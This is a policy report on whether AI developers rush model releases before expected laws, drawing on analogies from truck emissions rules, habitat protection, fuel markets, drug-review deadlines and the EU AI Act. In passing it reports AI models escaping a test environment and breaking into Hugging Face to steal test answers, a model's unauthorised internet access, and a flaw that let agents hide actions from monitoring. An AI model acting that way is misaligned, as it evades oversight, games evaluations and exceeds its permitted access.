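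Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of a new law. Toxic releases fell more where membership was higher. This supports the model, but customers, employees and local officials in those places may also have pushed companies to pollute less, whether or not a new law was likely.

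Campaigning for an AI law has probably become easier since the summer, because so many voters now care about the subject. The model would therefore predict more voluntary restraint, and both companies have shown some. But Anthropic has also been asking for a law, which would be strange if it wanted to prevent one. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. His November essay added limits on the speed of AI research done by AI. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

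Anthropic more plausibly wants a moderate law to make its rivals carry costs that it already carries than to head off a pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and a company whose main aim was to avoid strict rules would want the opposite. Anthropic's motive could be commercial, a real concern about safety, or both, since a common rule would let it be careful without falling behind. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* approvingly quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

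OpenAI's position is less developed. UA.News reported that, hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would suit OpenAI much better than the pause bill's permanent ban, so its proposal fits the model somewhat better than Anthropic's does.

### Accidents that bring a law closer

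A developer that rushes out a poorly tested model might cause an accident that leads politicians to pass a further law. Suppose, in the earlier example of a 180-day pause, that any rushed release has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and that the accident would lead to a law costing the developer $10 billion. This adds $500 million to the expected cost of rushing and shrinks the window in which rushing is profitable from 46 days to 34.

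That deterrent has two weaknesses. A stricter law would also burden the developer's rivals, but the developer has no reason to consider their losses. The threat also weakens as the expected law gets stricter, because a company that expects an indefinite pause doesn't have much more to fear from legislators.

Governments can respond quickly when AI alarms them, as they did in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this turned the Trump administration into a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic later had to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers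 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

An actual accident followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. By mid-September, a group of House Democrats wanted to delay recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Sanders introduced the pause bill nine days after that report. California has since sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

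Congress still hasn't passed a law, so for now a reckless developer has more to fear from federal officials and state attorneys general, who can also act much faster than a legislature. The spring restrictions were a response to what the models could do, and the break-in happened during internal testing. Neither followed an attempt to beat a legal deadline. These events support the claim that accidents increase pressure for regulation, but they don't show that developers hold back for that reason.

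### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026

The companies gave reasons for their main delays, and none of those reasons was an expected law.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model | The model's possible ability to carry out serious cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber capability |
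| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training to January | Better security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, usually after the main training run, called pretraining. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

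OpenAI's training pauses look mostly like responses to security failures. They came soon after problems the company had to fix and ended when it was satisfied with the fixes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, after the company had put new security requirements in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. Altman also said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to impress legislators, it could have chosen a less expensive measure than pausing training.

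Law may still have contributed to the Astra slowdown. OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow work on the model until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first published that framework in 2023, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one can be a legal risk as well as an embarrassment. The risk depends on which document a company submits, and thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its main safety policy. Any such effect would be compliance with a law already in force rather than anticipation of a future one.

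Political pressure is easier to see in the companies' agreements with outside evaluators. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would too. Later that month, both signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. OpenAI has since given four organisations access to its internal models and systems, which it said supports its commitment to independent assessments under the accord. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to grant this access, a stronger claim than OpenAI itself made.

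thezvi argues that the evaluators are getting less than the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Outside scrutiny has still produced some results. In an earlier pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

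Anthropic's behaviour is harder to explain. In August it said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it also described temporarily halting some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Both look like security measures. But Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the six-week delay in pretraining, so that delay is the best candidate for a response to expected rules.

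A share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, eight days before the elections, already disclosed a delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. So the company can't have been reacting to the Democrats' victory, though it may have expected them to win. The blog also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to look responsible. But the prospectus presented the delay to investors as a risk, because safety work could leave the company behind its competitors.

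Anthropic had moved in the other direction earlier in the year. It used to promise that it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, and New York had already enacted the RAISE Act, but these disclosure laws did not stop Anthropic from loosening its own rules. Nine months later, it accepted a six-week delay in a race that Amodei described as close. By then its models were more capable, OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and a much stricter law had become conceivable. Because all three changed at once, it is impossible to say how much the prospect of legislation contributed to Anthropic's change in behavior.

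Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, which is some evidence against a rush to train. A developer trying to start before the RAISE Act took effect on 1 January, or before the new Congress met two days later, would have kept to November. This is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to an expected pause, because the RAISE Act imposes too small a burden for developers to rush to avoid it, and few people expect Congress to pass a pause in early 2027.

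The delay also doesn't mean that Anthropic is developing AI more slowly than it used to. If it is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. And it hasn't stopped completely, since smaller research projects are continuing.

Holding models back could also make a later rush easier. According to employees whose accounts Exame relayed, both companies have unreleased models that surpass anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved that model. If a pause on new releases suddenly looked likely, a company could release such models without training anything new.

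## What businesses did before deadlines in other industries

Most of the evidence on how companies behave before a restrictive law takes effect comes from outside AI. Truck buyers, landowners and coal producers have all expected something they could do to become more expensive or illegal. Some of them rushed to act first, but in other cases economists looked for a rush and found a small one or none.

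### Trucks bought before the 2007 engine standards

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised a rule that cut the soot and nitrogen oxides allowed from new heavy diesel engines by about 90 per cent, starting with model year 2007. Trucks already on the road were exempt. EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, which could exceed $100,000, and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Truck makers and industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Many haulage companies were unfamiliar with the technology, and some analysts advised them to buy early.

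Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that companies bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standards took effect and that sales then fell by about as much. They described their method in an earlier version (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017). They predicted monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, from 1991 to 2015 using the size of the economy, the oil price, the year and the season. They then compared actual sales with the predictions around July 2007, which they treated as the date the standards took effect. In the seven months before that date, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, or roughly 30 per cent of an average month's sales. In the seven months after it, they bought about 5,200 fewer a month than predicted.

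On this estimate, the rule led companies to buy trucks earlier but not to buy more in total. The early trucks were dirtier than the ones companies would otherwise have bought later, and the published study puts the damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes. That is equivalent to about 20 deaths at $6 million each, roughly the value EPA used at the time. The rule's expected benefits were far larger, since EPA projected that it would eventually prevent 8,300 deaths a year. Some of the early purchases may have reduced pollution at first, because a glut of new trucks lowers freight rates and puts the oldest trucks out of use.

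The estimate of 31,164 is much less certain than it looks. The economists found no suitable comparison group, so they had to rely on their prediction of normal sales. The year was unusual, since oil prices rose by 66 per cent in 2007 and a recession began that December. They also chose the seven-month period after seeing where sales had departed from the prediction. When they used five months instead, the estimated surge shrank to about 2,250 trucks a month, and when they used six, it grew to about 7,400.

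*Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) examines an engine rule that it dates from January 2007. The Sierra Club and two other advocacy groups commissioned the paper, which uses cars and light trucks as a comparison group because the rule didn't apply to them. It finds that sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38 per cent above expectations in the six months before the rule, but not significantly below expectations in the six months after. Freeman and colleagues argue that if customers had bought trucks early, sales should have fallen immediately afterwards, so something else probably caused the surge.

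That test seems too strict. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2007), so customers could have kept buying them for some time after January. For Class 8 trucks alone, Freeman and colleagues found sales 45 per cent above expectations in the year before the rule and 23 per cent below them in the year after. They suggest that the approaching recession caused the fall. This may be partly right, since heavy truck sales have peaked before every recession since the early 1970s. But the trade press was already describing early purchases in March 2007, when analysts put them at around 55,000 trucks. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which forecasts truck sales, called the report's conclusion nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

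Other estimates of the rush before the same rule range from zero to 119,000 Class 8 trucks. Researchers disagree about which months came before the deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins count early 2007 as before it and find unusually high sales, while a study for EPA counts the same months as after it and finds unusually low sales. There probably was a rush, but nobody has a reliable figure for its size.

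The evidence is weaker for other truck standards. EPA and most engine makers had agreed in a court settlement to bring the 2004 standards forward to October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that US and Canadian truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before that date. They didn't check whether production fell afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether buyers had only bought earlier than planned. But Freeman and colleagues found that US sales were 21 per cent below expectations before the date and 23 per cent below expectations after it. Their comparison with cars may be misleading, because carmakers had been offering interest-free loans since late 2001. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who didn't use that comparison, also found no strong surge in 2002.

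Neither study found a surge before the 2010 standards. Freeman and colleagues also found none before the 2014 rules, which cut fuel use and so saved truck owners money. The 2007 rule was the most expensive of the series and required the least familiar technology. Even so, buyers had six years' notice and seem to have waited until the last year or so before it took effect to buy trucks early, since a truck bought much sooner would have worn out sooner.

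### The rush before the 2027 truck rule

In December 2022 EPA set a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides from trucks, starting with model year 2027, but in 2025 it was unclear whether the Trump administration would keep it. That November, word spread that EPA would keep both the limit and the date. Orders for Class 8 trucks in North America then more than doubled in a month, to 42,200 in December, according to FTR, a firm that tracks them. FTR analyst Dan Moyer attributed the jump to orders that companies had put off and to the start of a "modest" rush.

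By the summer, customers had ordered about 35,000 more trucks for the second half of 2026 than manufacturers could build, according to FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (2026). Orders through August were 111 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the rule caused only part of that increase. A driver shortage had raised freight rates, hauliers were more profitable, and orders in 2025 had been weak.

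Many truck buyers put off ordering in the autumn. EPA had proposed in July to let manufacturers keep selling current engines if they paid a penalty. Manufacturers would probably pass on $6,000 to $7,000 of the penalty per truck, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 for an engine that met the new limit, according to *Class 8 preliminary net orders up in September*. But EPA had not settled the size of the penalty, and a buyer who ordered at once might choose the wrong engine. ACT Research counted 13,500 orders in October, 45 per cent fewer than a year before. FleetOwner's *Despite order delays, Daimler plans no significant Q1 downshift* (2026) reports that Daimler Truck's North American orders fell from more than 59,000 in the first quarter to about 29,400 in the third, although the company's executives expected demand to hold up in 2027.

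Some of the fall in orders must be due to the earlier rush and the full factories, not uncertainty. Still, this one rule made buyers wait while its future was in doubt, rush once they were confident of the date, and wait again to learn what it would cost them. Data from the first half of 2026 alone would show only the rush.

### Landowners who acted before a species arrived

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat, even on private land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South, so a landowner who lets pines grow old may attract the birds and lose the right to fell the trees. Felling the pines while they are young avoids that risk.

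*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. It compared plots close to known woodpecker colonies with plots further away, where the birds were less likely to arrive. Owners near colonies were more likely to fell their trees and felled them at a younger age. Forests near colonies may differ from other forests in ways the data don't capture, so proximity is an imperfect measure of the legal threat. An earlier conference paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found the response among industrial landowners but not among other private ones. Similarly, large fleets seem to have done most of the early truck buying in 2006.

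This behaviour didn't last, or at least became much harder to detect. Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early felling in North Carolina in the 1980s, but little evidence of it in the 1990s. One possible reason is that wildlife agencies began offering landowners agreements about woodpeckers in 1995. According to News From The States, an owner who signs one promises to maintain the number of birds already on the property, but if more arrive, may remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice. This takes away the reason to fell trees before new birds appear, but the 2004 paper doesn't show that the agreements caused the change.

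The same paper found that protection reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees and has no reason to evade its own law. The Cato Institute (2007), a libertarian think tank, called four studies of private land "powerful evidence" that the Act may be endangering species there. Even if that is right about private land in the 1980s, it doesn't show that the Act harmed species overall.

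*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) covers a case with a clearer date. After listing a small desert owl as endangered, the government published a map of proposed habitat around Tucson, Arizona, in December 1998 and finalized it about six months later. The study compared land inside the proposed boundaries with similar land outside them. Owners inside developed their land roughly a year earlier on average. Land inside also lost value when the map came out, which suggests that buyers expected the restrictions to be costly. The comparison group makes this one of the stronger studies, but it covers one species near one fast-growing city, and land suitable for owls may have appealed to builders for other reasons.

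The harm from building a year early depends on whether the owner would have built on the land anyway. If so, the owl loses one year of habitat, but if the restrictions would have kept the land empty, it loses the habitat for good. The houses also outlasted the rule their owners were trying to avoid, since the government took the Tucson owl off the endangered list in 2006 after builders challenged the listing in court.

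### Coal and oil before pollution and climate laws

Fossil fuel markets provide the most direct tests of the green paradox, in which an expected law makes owners sell fuel sooner. In November 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program to limit sulphur dioxide from power plants. The limits took effect in January 1995 for 110 of the dirtiest plants and five years later for most others. Producers of high-sulphur coal therefore had about four years to sell as much as they could before the first limits began.

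Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, studied data on coal deliveries to power plants in those years. They found strong evidence that prices fell, some indication that plants burned more coal, and no convincing evidence that sulphur dioxide emissions rose. Sellers can cut prices quickly, but plants buy much of their coal under long contracts and need only enough to meet demand for electricity. The law may not have caused the whole fall in prices, because cheaper rail transport was bringing low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to plants in the Midwest at the same time.

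Energy markets also reacted to a bill that never became law. In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions from 2012. The Senate worked on its own version until the effort suddenly collapsed in April 2010. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, used that collapse to estimate that the prospect of a law had increased carbon dioxide emissions by more than 12 million tons before then.

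That increase is only about 0.2 per cent of one year's US carbon dioxide emissions, so the bill would quickly have offset it had it become law. Because the bill failed, no later reduction offset the increase.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found signs of a larger effect in oil. They compared daily changes in oil futures prices with the odds of Waxman–Markey becoming law on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. When the odds rose, oil prices fell, even for oil to be delivered years later. The economists calculated that passage of the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 to 4 per cent. They inferred this from prices and did not measure consumption directly. Other news that affected both the economy and the bill's chances could also have moved prices, although daily comparisons reduce that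 problem.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Lemoine estimated emissions while the bill's fate was uncertain, and Norman and Schlenker estimated what would have happened if passage had become certain. Even so, the newer study is a good reason not to dismiss the green paradox just because the Acid Rain Program showed so little of it.

Expected laws can also discourage investment in fossil fuels, because a new coal plant takes decades to repay its cost. Bauer, McGlade and colleagues (2018), in *Divestment Prevails over the Green Paradox When Anticipating Strong Future Climate Policies*, simulated both this effect and early fuel sales in two models of the world's energy system. Under most of the policies they tried, companies started to withdraw from coal power about ten years before the law took effect, and this reduced emissions by more than early fuel sales raised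 them. These results are simulated, but they show why counting only early sales can give the wrong answer about emissions.

### Old equipment that outlived the rules

A rule that exempts existing equipment gives its owners another reason, besides the usual cost of buying new equipment, to delay replacing it. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who showed in 1982 how stricter standards for new cars could keep old ones on the road. In the truck study's model, a higher price for new trucks also raises freight rates, so old trucks stay profitable for longer.

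Power plants are the best-known example. From the 1970s, the Clean Air Act required new coal plants to install expensive pollution controls but mostly exempted existing ones. Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, argued that such rules slow the replacement of old plants, raise the cost of cutting pollution, and can make pollution worse for a time. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, used data on 44 electricity companies from 1969 to 1983 to estimate that the rules had made the companies' equipment about three years older on average. They found no significant effect on total emissions.

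More recent work found larger effects. Bialek, Gregory and Revesz (2022), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, used differences in state limits to compare coal-fired boilers that were exempt from federal limits on sulphur dioxide with boilers that weren't. They found that exempt boilers stayed open longer, ran more and polluted more. The study covers many more years than the 1993 one, so it can include plants that ran decades longer than their builders had expected.

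The exemption also affected how owners maintained their plants. A plant could lose it by making a "major modification", and the line between that and routine repair was unclear. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that plants at greater risk of losing their exemption spent less on new equipment when enforcement became stricter, but no clear effect on emissions. A developer might similarly avoid fixing an exempt AI model if the fix would bring it under the new rules.

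Some old machines survive for reasons other than an exemption. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's forecasts for the 2007 truck rule with actual results by 2022. Emissions were 0.71 million tons higher than EPA had predicted, and the largest source of error was that owners scrapped old trucks more slowly than expected. But recalculating EPA's forecast without the rule, using the actual figures, also raised it by 0.59 million tons. Much of the error was therefore unrelated to the rule, and the study doesn't show that the rule made owners keep their trucks.

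### Drug approvals near a deadline

The cases so far are mostly about how much people bought, built or burned early. A study of drug approvals examines whether hurried decisions were worse. The deadline there applied to the regulator, while the companies waited for its decision.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review most applications by a deadline. The deadline was at first six months for priority drugs and a year for others, and the FDA later cut the year to ten months. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied new drugs submitted since 1950 and found that, after the FDA adopted deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before each drug's deadline.

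Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a serious new safety warning, compared with drugs it approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. The FDA may also take longer over drugs whose risks are harder to judge, and such drugs would be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if nobody had rushed.

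Within months, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA challenged the finding in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. They wrote that the study had misclassified some drugs and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own data. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data but defended their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. They also suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

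Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that those drugs were associated with more reports of serious harm. A year later, Monge, Sigelman and colleagues at the FDA tested both kinds of deadline in *JAMA Network Open* and found no such association. It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines, but researchers still disagree about whether those approvals are linked to more harm. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the FDA is defending its own reviews and Carpenter is defending his earlier work.

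A law that requires AI developers to get approval before a release could put its regulator in the FDA's position, especially if a model is automatically approved when the regulator misses a deadline. Under the pause bill, the new department might have a queue of finished models to review as soon as the pause ended.

### How the cases compare with frontier AI

| Case | Lead time | What early action escaped | Ease of speeding up | Whether the surge reversed |
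|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, 2007 standards | About six years | Cost of the new engine, for the truck's whole life | Easy until factories filled up | Largely, within about a year |
| Trucks, 2027 standards | About four years | The same | Hard after factories sold out | Orders fell in autumn 2026; too early to judge |
| North Carolina timber | No fixed date; the duty begins when birds arrive | Logging limits, until trees grow old again | Easy | Only over decades, as trees regrow |
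| Tucson land | About six months between draft and final map | Limits on building | Moderate | No, because the buildings stay |
| Coal before the Acid Rain Program | About four years | Limits on emissions before 1995 | Easy to cut prices, hard to burn more | No clear rise in emissions to reverse |
| Waxman–Markey | More than two years, but the bill failed | A possible cap from 2012 | Easy to cut prices, slower to sell more | The incentive ended with the bill |
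| Old power plants | Not a rush | Strict limits, often for decades | Owners only had to keep plants running | The effect built up over time |
| Drug reviews | Six to twelve months for each application | Nothing; the regulator avoided missing its target | Moderate | Approvals stood unless a drug was withdrawn |
| Frontier AI under a pause | Uncertain; perhaps none after signature | Possibly the ban on release, but not the ban on updates | Easy for finished models, hard for new training | Unknown |

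The truck cases also suggest that developers would rush to release models rather than to train them. A developer with a finished model resembles a dealer with a yard full of 2006 trucks, while one that still has to train its model is more like a haulage company looking for a factory slot in August 2026.

Frontier developers are also large companies with lawyers and forecasters, like the fleets and timber companies that responded most. They will certainly know about a Senate vote on such a law, whereas a small landowner might not have known that a woodpecker colony was nearby.

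An exemption is probably worth less for an AI model than for a truck or power plant. A truck bought in 2006 could work for more than a decade without the new equipment, while a frontier model that its developer can't update may fall behind rival models within months. But if the pause also stopped every rival from improving its models, an exempt model would keep its value for longer.

AI developers could lose much more than the businesses in these cases. The 2007 truck rule raised the cost of a new truck by less than a tenth on most estimates, and buyers could still get one afterwards. A pause would stop developers from releasing new models. The habitat rules come closest to a pause, since they could prevent owners from using land as planned. They brought development forward by about a year in Tucson, but no landowner there stood to lose a business the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

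Another difference from truck buying is that an early AI release can give rivals more reason to hurry. When one haulage company buys early, it adds to the supply of trucks and lowers freight rates, so the next company has less reason to buy early, which limits the rush.

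## Model releases around AI laws since 2025

If developers hurry to release their most capable models before AI laws take effect, their release dates might show it. The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. August 2025 is the best place to look for a rush, because the EU temporarily exempted models that were already on the market.

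### The EU's transition clause

Under the third paragraph of Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2027. The EU changed other parts of the article in 2026 but kept these dates. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore had two years to meet duties that would have applied immediately if it had released the model a day later.

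Releasing a model early also gave developers lasting relief from some of the Act's requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that developers don't have to retrain older models, or make them "unlearn" data, if that is impossible or if retrieving the original data would be disproportionately hard. The Act also requires a public summary of each model's training data, but under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of older models may leave gaps if they explain them.

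The exemption might also cover later improvements. Orrick, another law firm, reads the official guidelines in *EU Commission* (2025) as treating whatever the original developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. Open Future, a European think tank, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present a future "4.5" or "3.1" as an update to keep the longer deadline. An exempt model in the EU could then be worth more than one that escaped the pause bill, because the bill would ban the developer from modifying the model.

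However, developers learned these details only 15 days before the duties began, when the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July. That was enough time to rush out a finished model, but not to plan a training run around the exemption.

The exemption also protected developers less than its two-year length suggests. The European Commission could not demand information, recall a model or fine its developer until 2 August 2026, so a developer that neglected its duties for a new model ran little immediate risk before then. From that date, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An early release therefore mainly protected a model from enforcement between August 2026 and August 2027, by which time the developer would almost certainly have a better one on sale.

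### Three models that missed the date

On 1 August 2025, the newsletter *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (VasuGPT, 2025) claimed that OpenAI was racing to release GPT-5 before the EU's rules applied. OpenAI released it on 7 August, five days after the rules began to apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic also released models on 5 August, the same week as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone can download (MBHB, *AI News Roundup*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* described as a competitive move made in anticipation of GPT-5. All three releases would have qualified for the exemption if they had come less than a week sooner.

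GPT-OSS is the most informative of them, because OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-July. On 11 July Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests, and it came out three days too late for the exemption. A company determined to beat the EU date would probably not have accepted that delay. But OpenAI had less to gain from the exemption for an open model than for a closed one, because the Act already excuses many open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

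The timing of one release is consistent with a rush. Google made Gemini 2.5 Deep Think available to its highest-paying subscribers on 1 August, the last day to qualify for the exemption. But Google had announced Deep Think in May, and it probably had the exemption already because it is a version of Gemini 2.5, which had been on the market for months.

The lack of a rush roughly fits the earlier estimate that a hypothetical law costing $10 million to comply with would justify releasing only about four days early. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the EU duties cost it, but the company evidently didn't think the exemption was worth giving up six days of work on GPT-5.

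### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

A developer can also avoid EU rules by keeping a model out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, where it delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its models.

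Of the 68 delays and non-releases, the report tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation. Most of these involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Its attributions rely on public sources, so they may miss some of the companies' real reasons. The report has not had formal peer review.

Euronews (2026) covered the report with the claim that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for delays. They may well be complaining more, but the report found that the delays themselves had become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. (They did limit some models to selected customers.)

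Developers had not held models back from Europe by May 2026, which suggests that the AI Act's duties were a light burden, at least before anyone could enforce them. The report covers only ten months of the duties and none of the period since enforcement began.

### Paperwork that arrived just before enforcement

Developers did time some of their work to the legal dates, but this was mostly writing documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that by December 2025, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral had released new models in the EU without a meaningful summary of their training data, and suggested that the companies were "effectively buying time" until enforcement began. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing how the rules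 applied to newer models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries in March.

OpenAI waited months to publish training summaries for two models it had already released in the EU. It released GPT-5.2 there on 11 December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, 231 days later and three days before enforcement began. It released GPT-5.5 there on 23 April 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. OpenAI was much quicker once the Commission could issue fines. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the company started to roll out the model.

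Other companies were late too. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AI Accountability Lab, reported 39 summaries found by 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, with 46 still missing. The missing summaries include those for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-OSS, which came out three days after the duties began. GPT-5 is on neither list, and the lab doesn't explain why. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since the lab complained that companies made them very hard to find.

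American deadlines had a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic posted new documents about their training data when AB 2013, a separate California training-data law, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

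A developer that can release a model and put off the paperwork for seven months has little reason to rush the release. OpenAI could postpone its training summary for GPT-5.2 until the summer whether or not the model qualified for the exemption.

### Releases around the other dates

The table shows the main releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, plus xAI's Grok 4, within eight weeks of each date.

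| Legal date | Eight weeks before | Eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025: EU duties begin | o3-pro (10 June), Grok 4 (9 July), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
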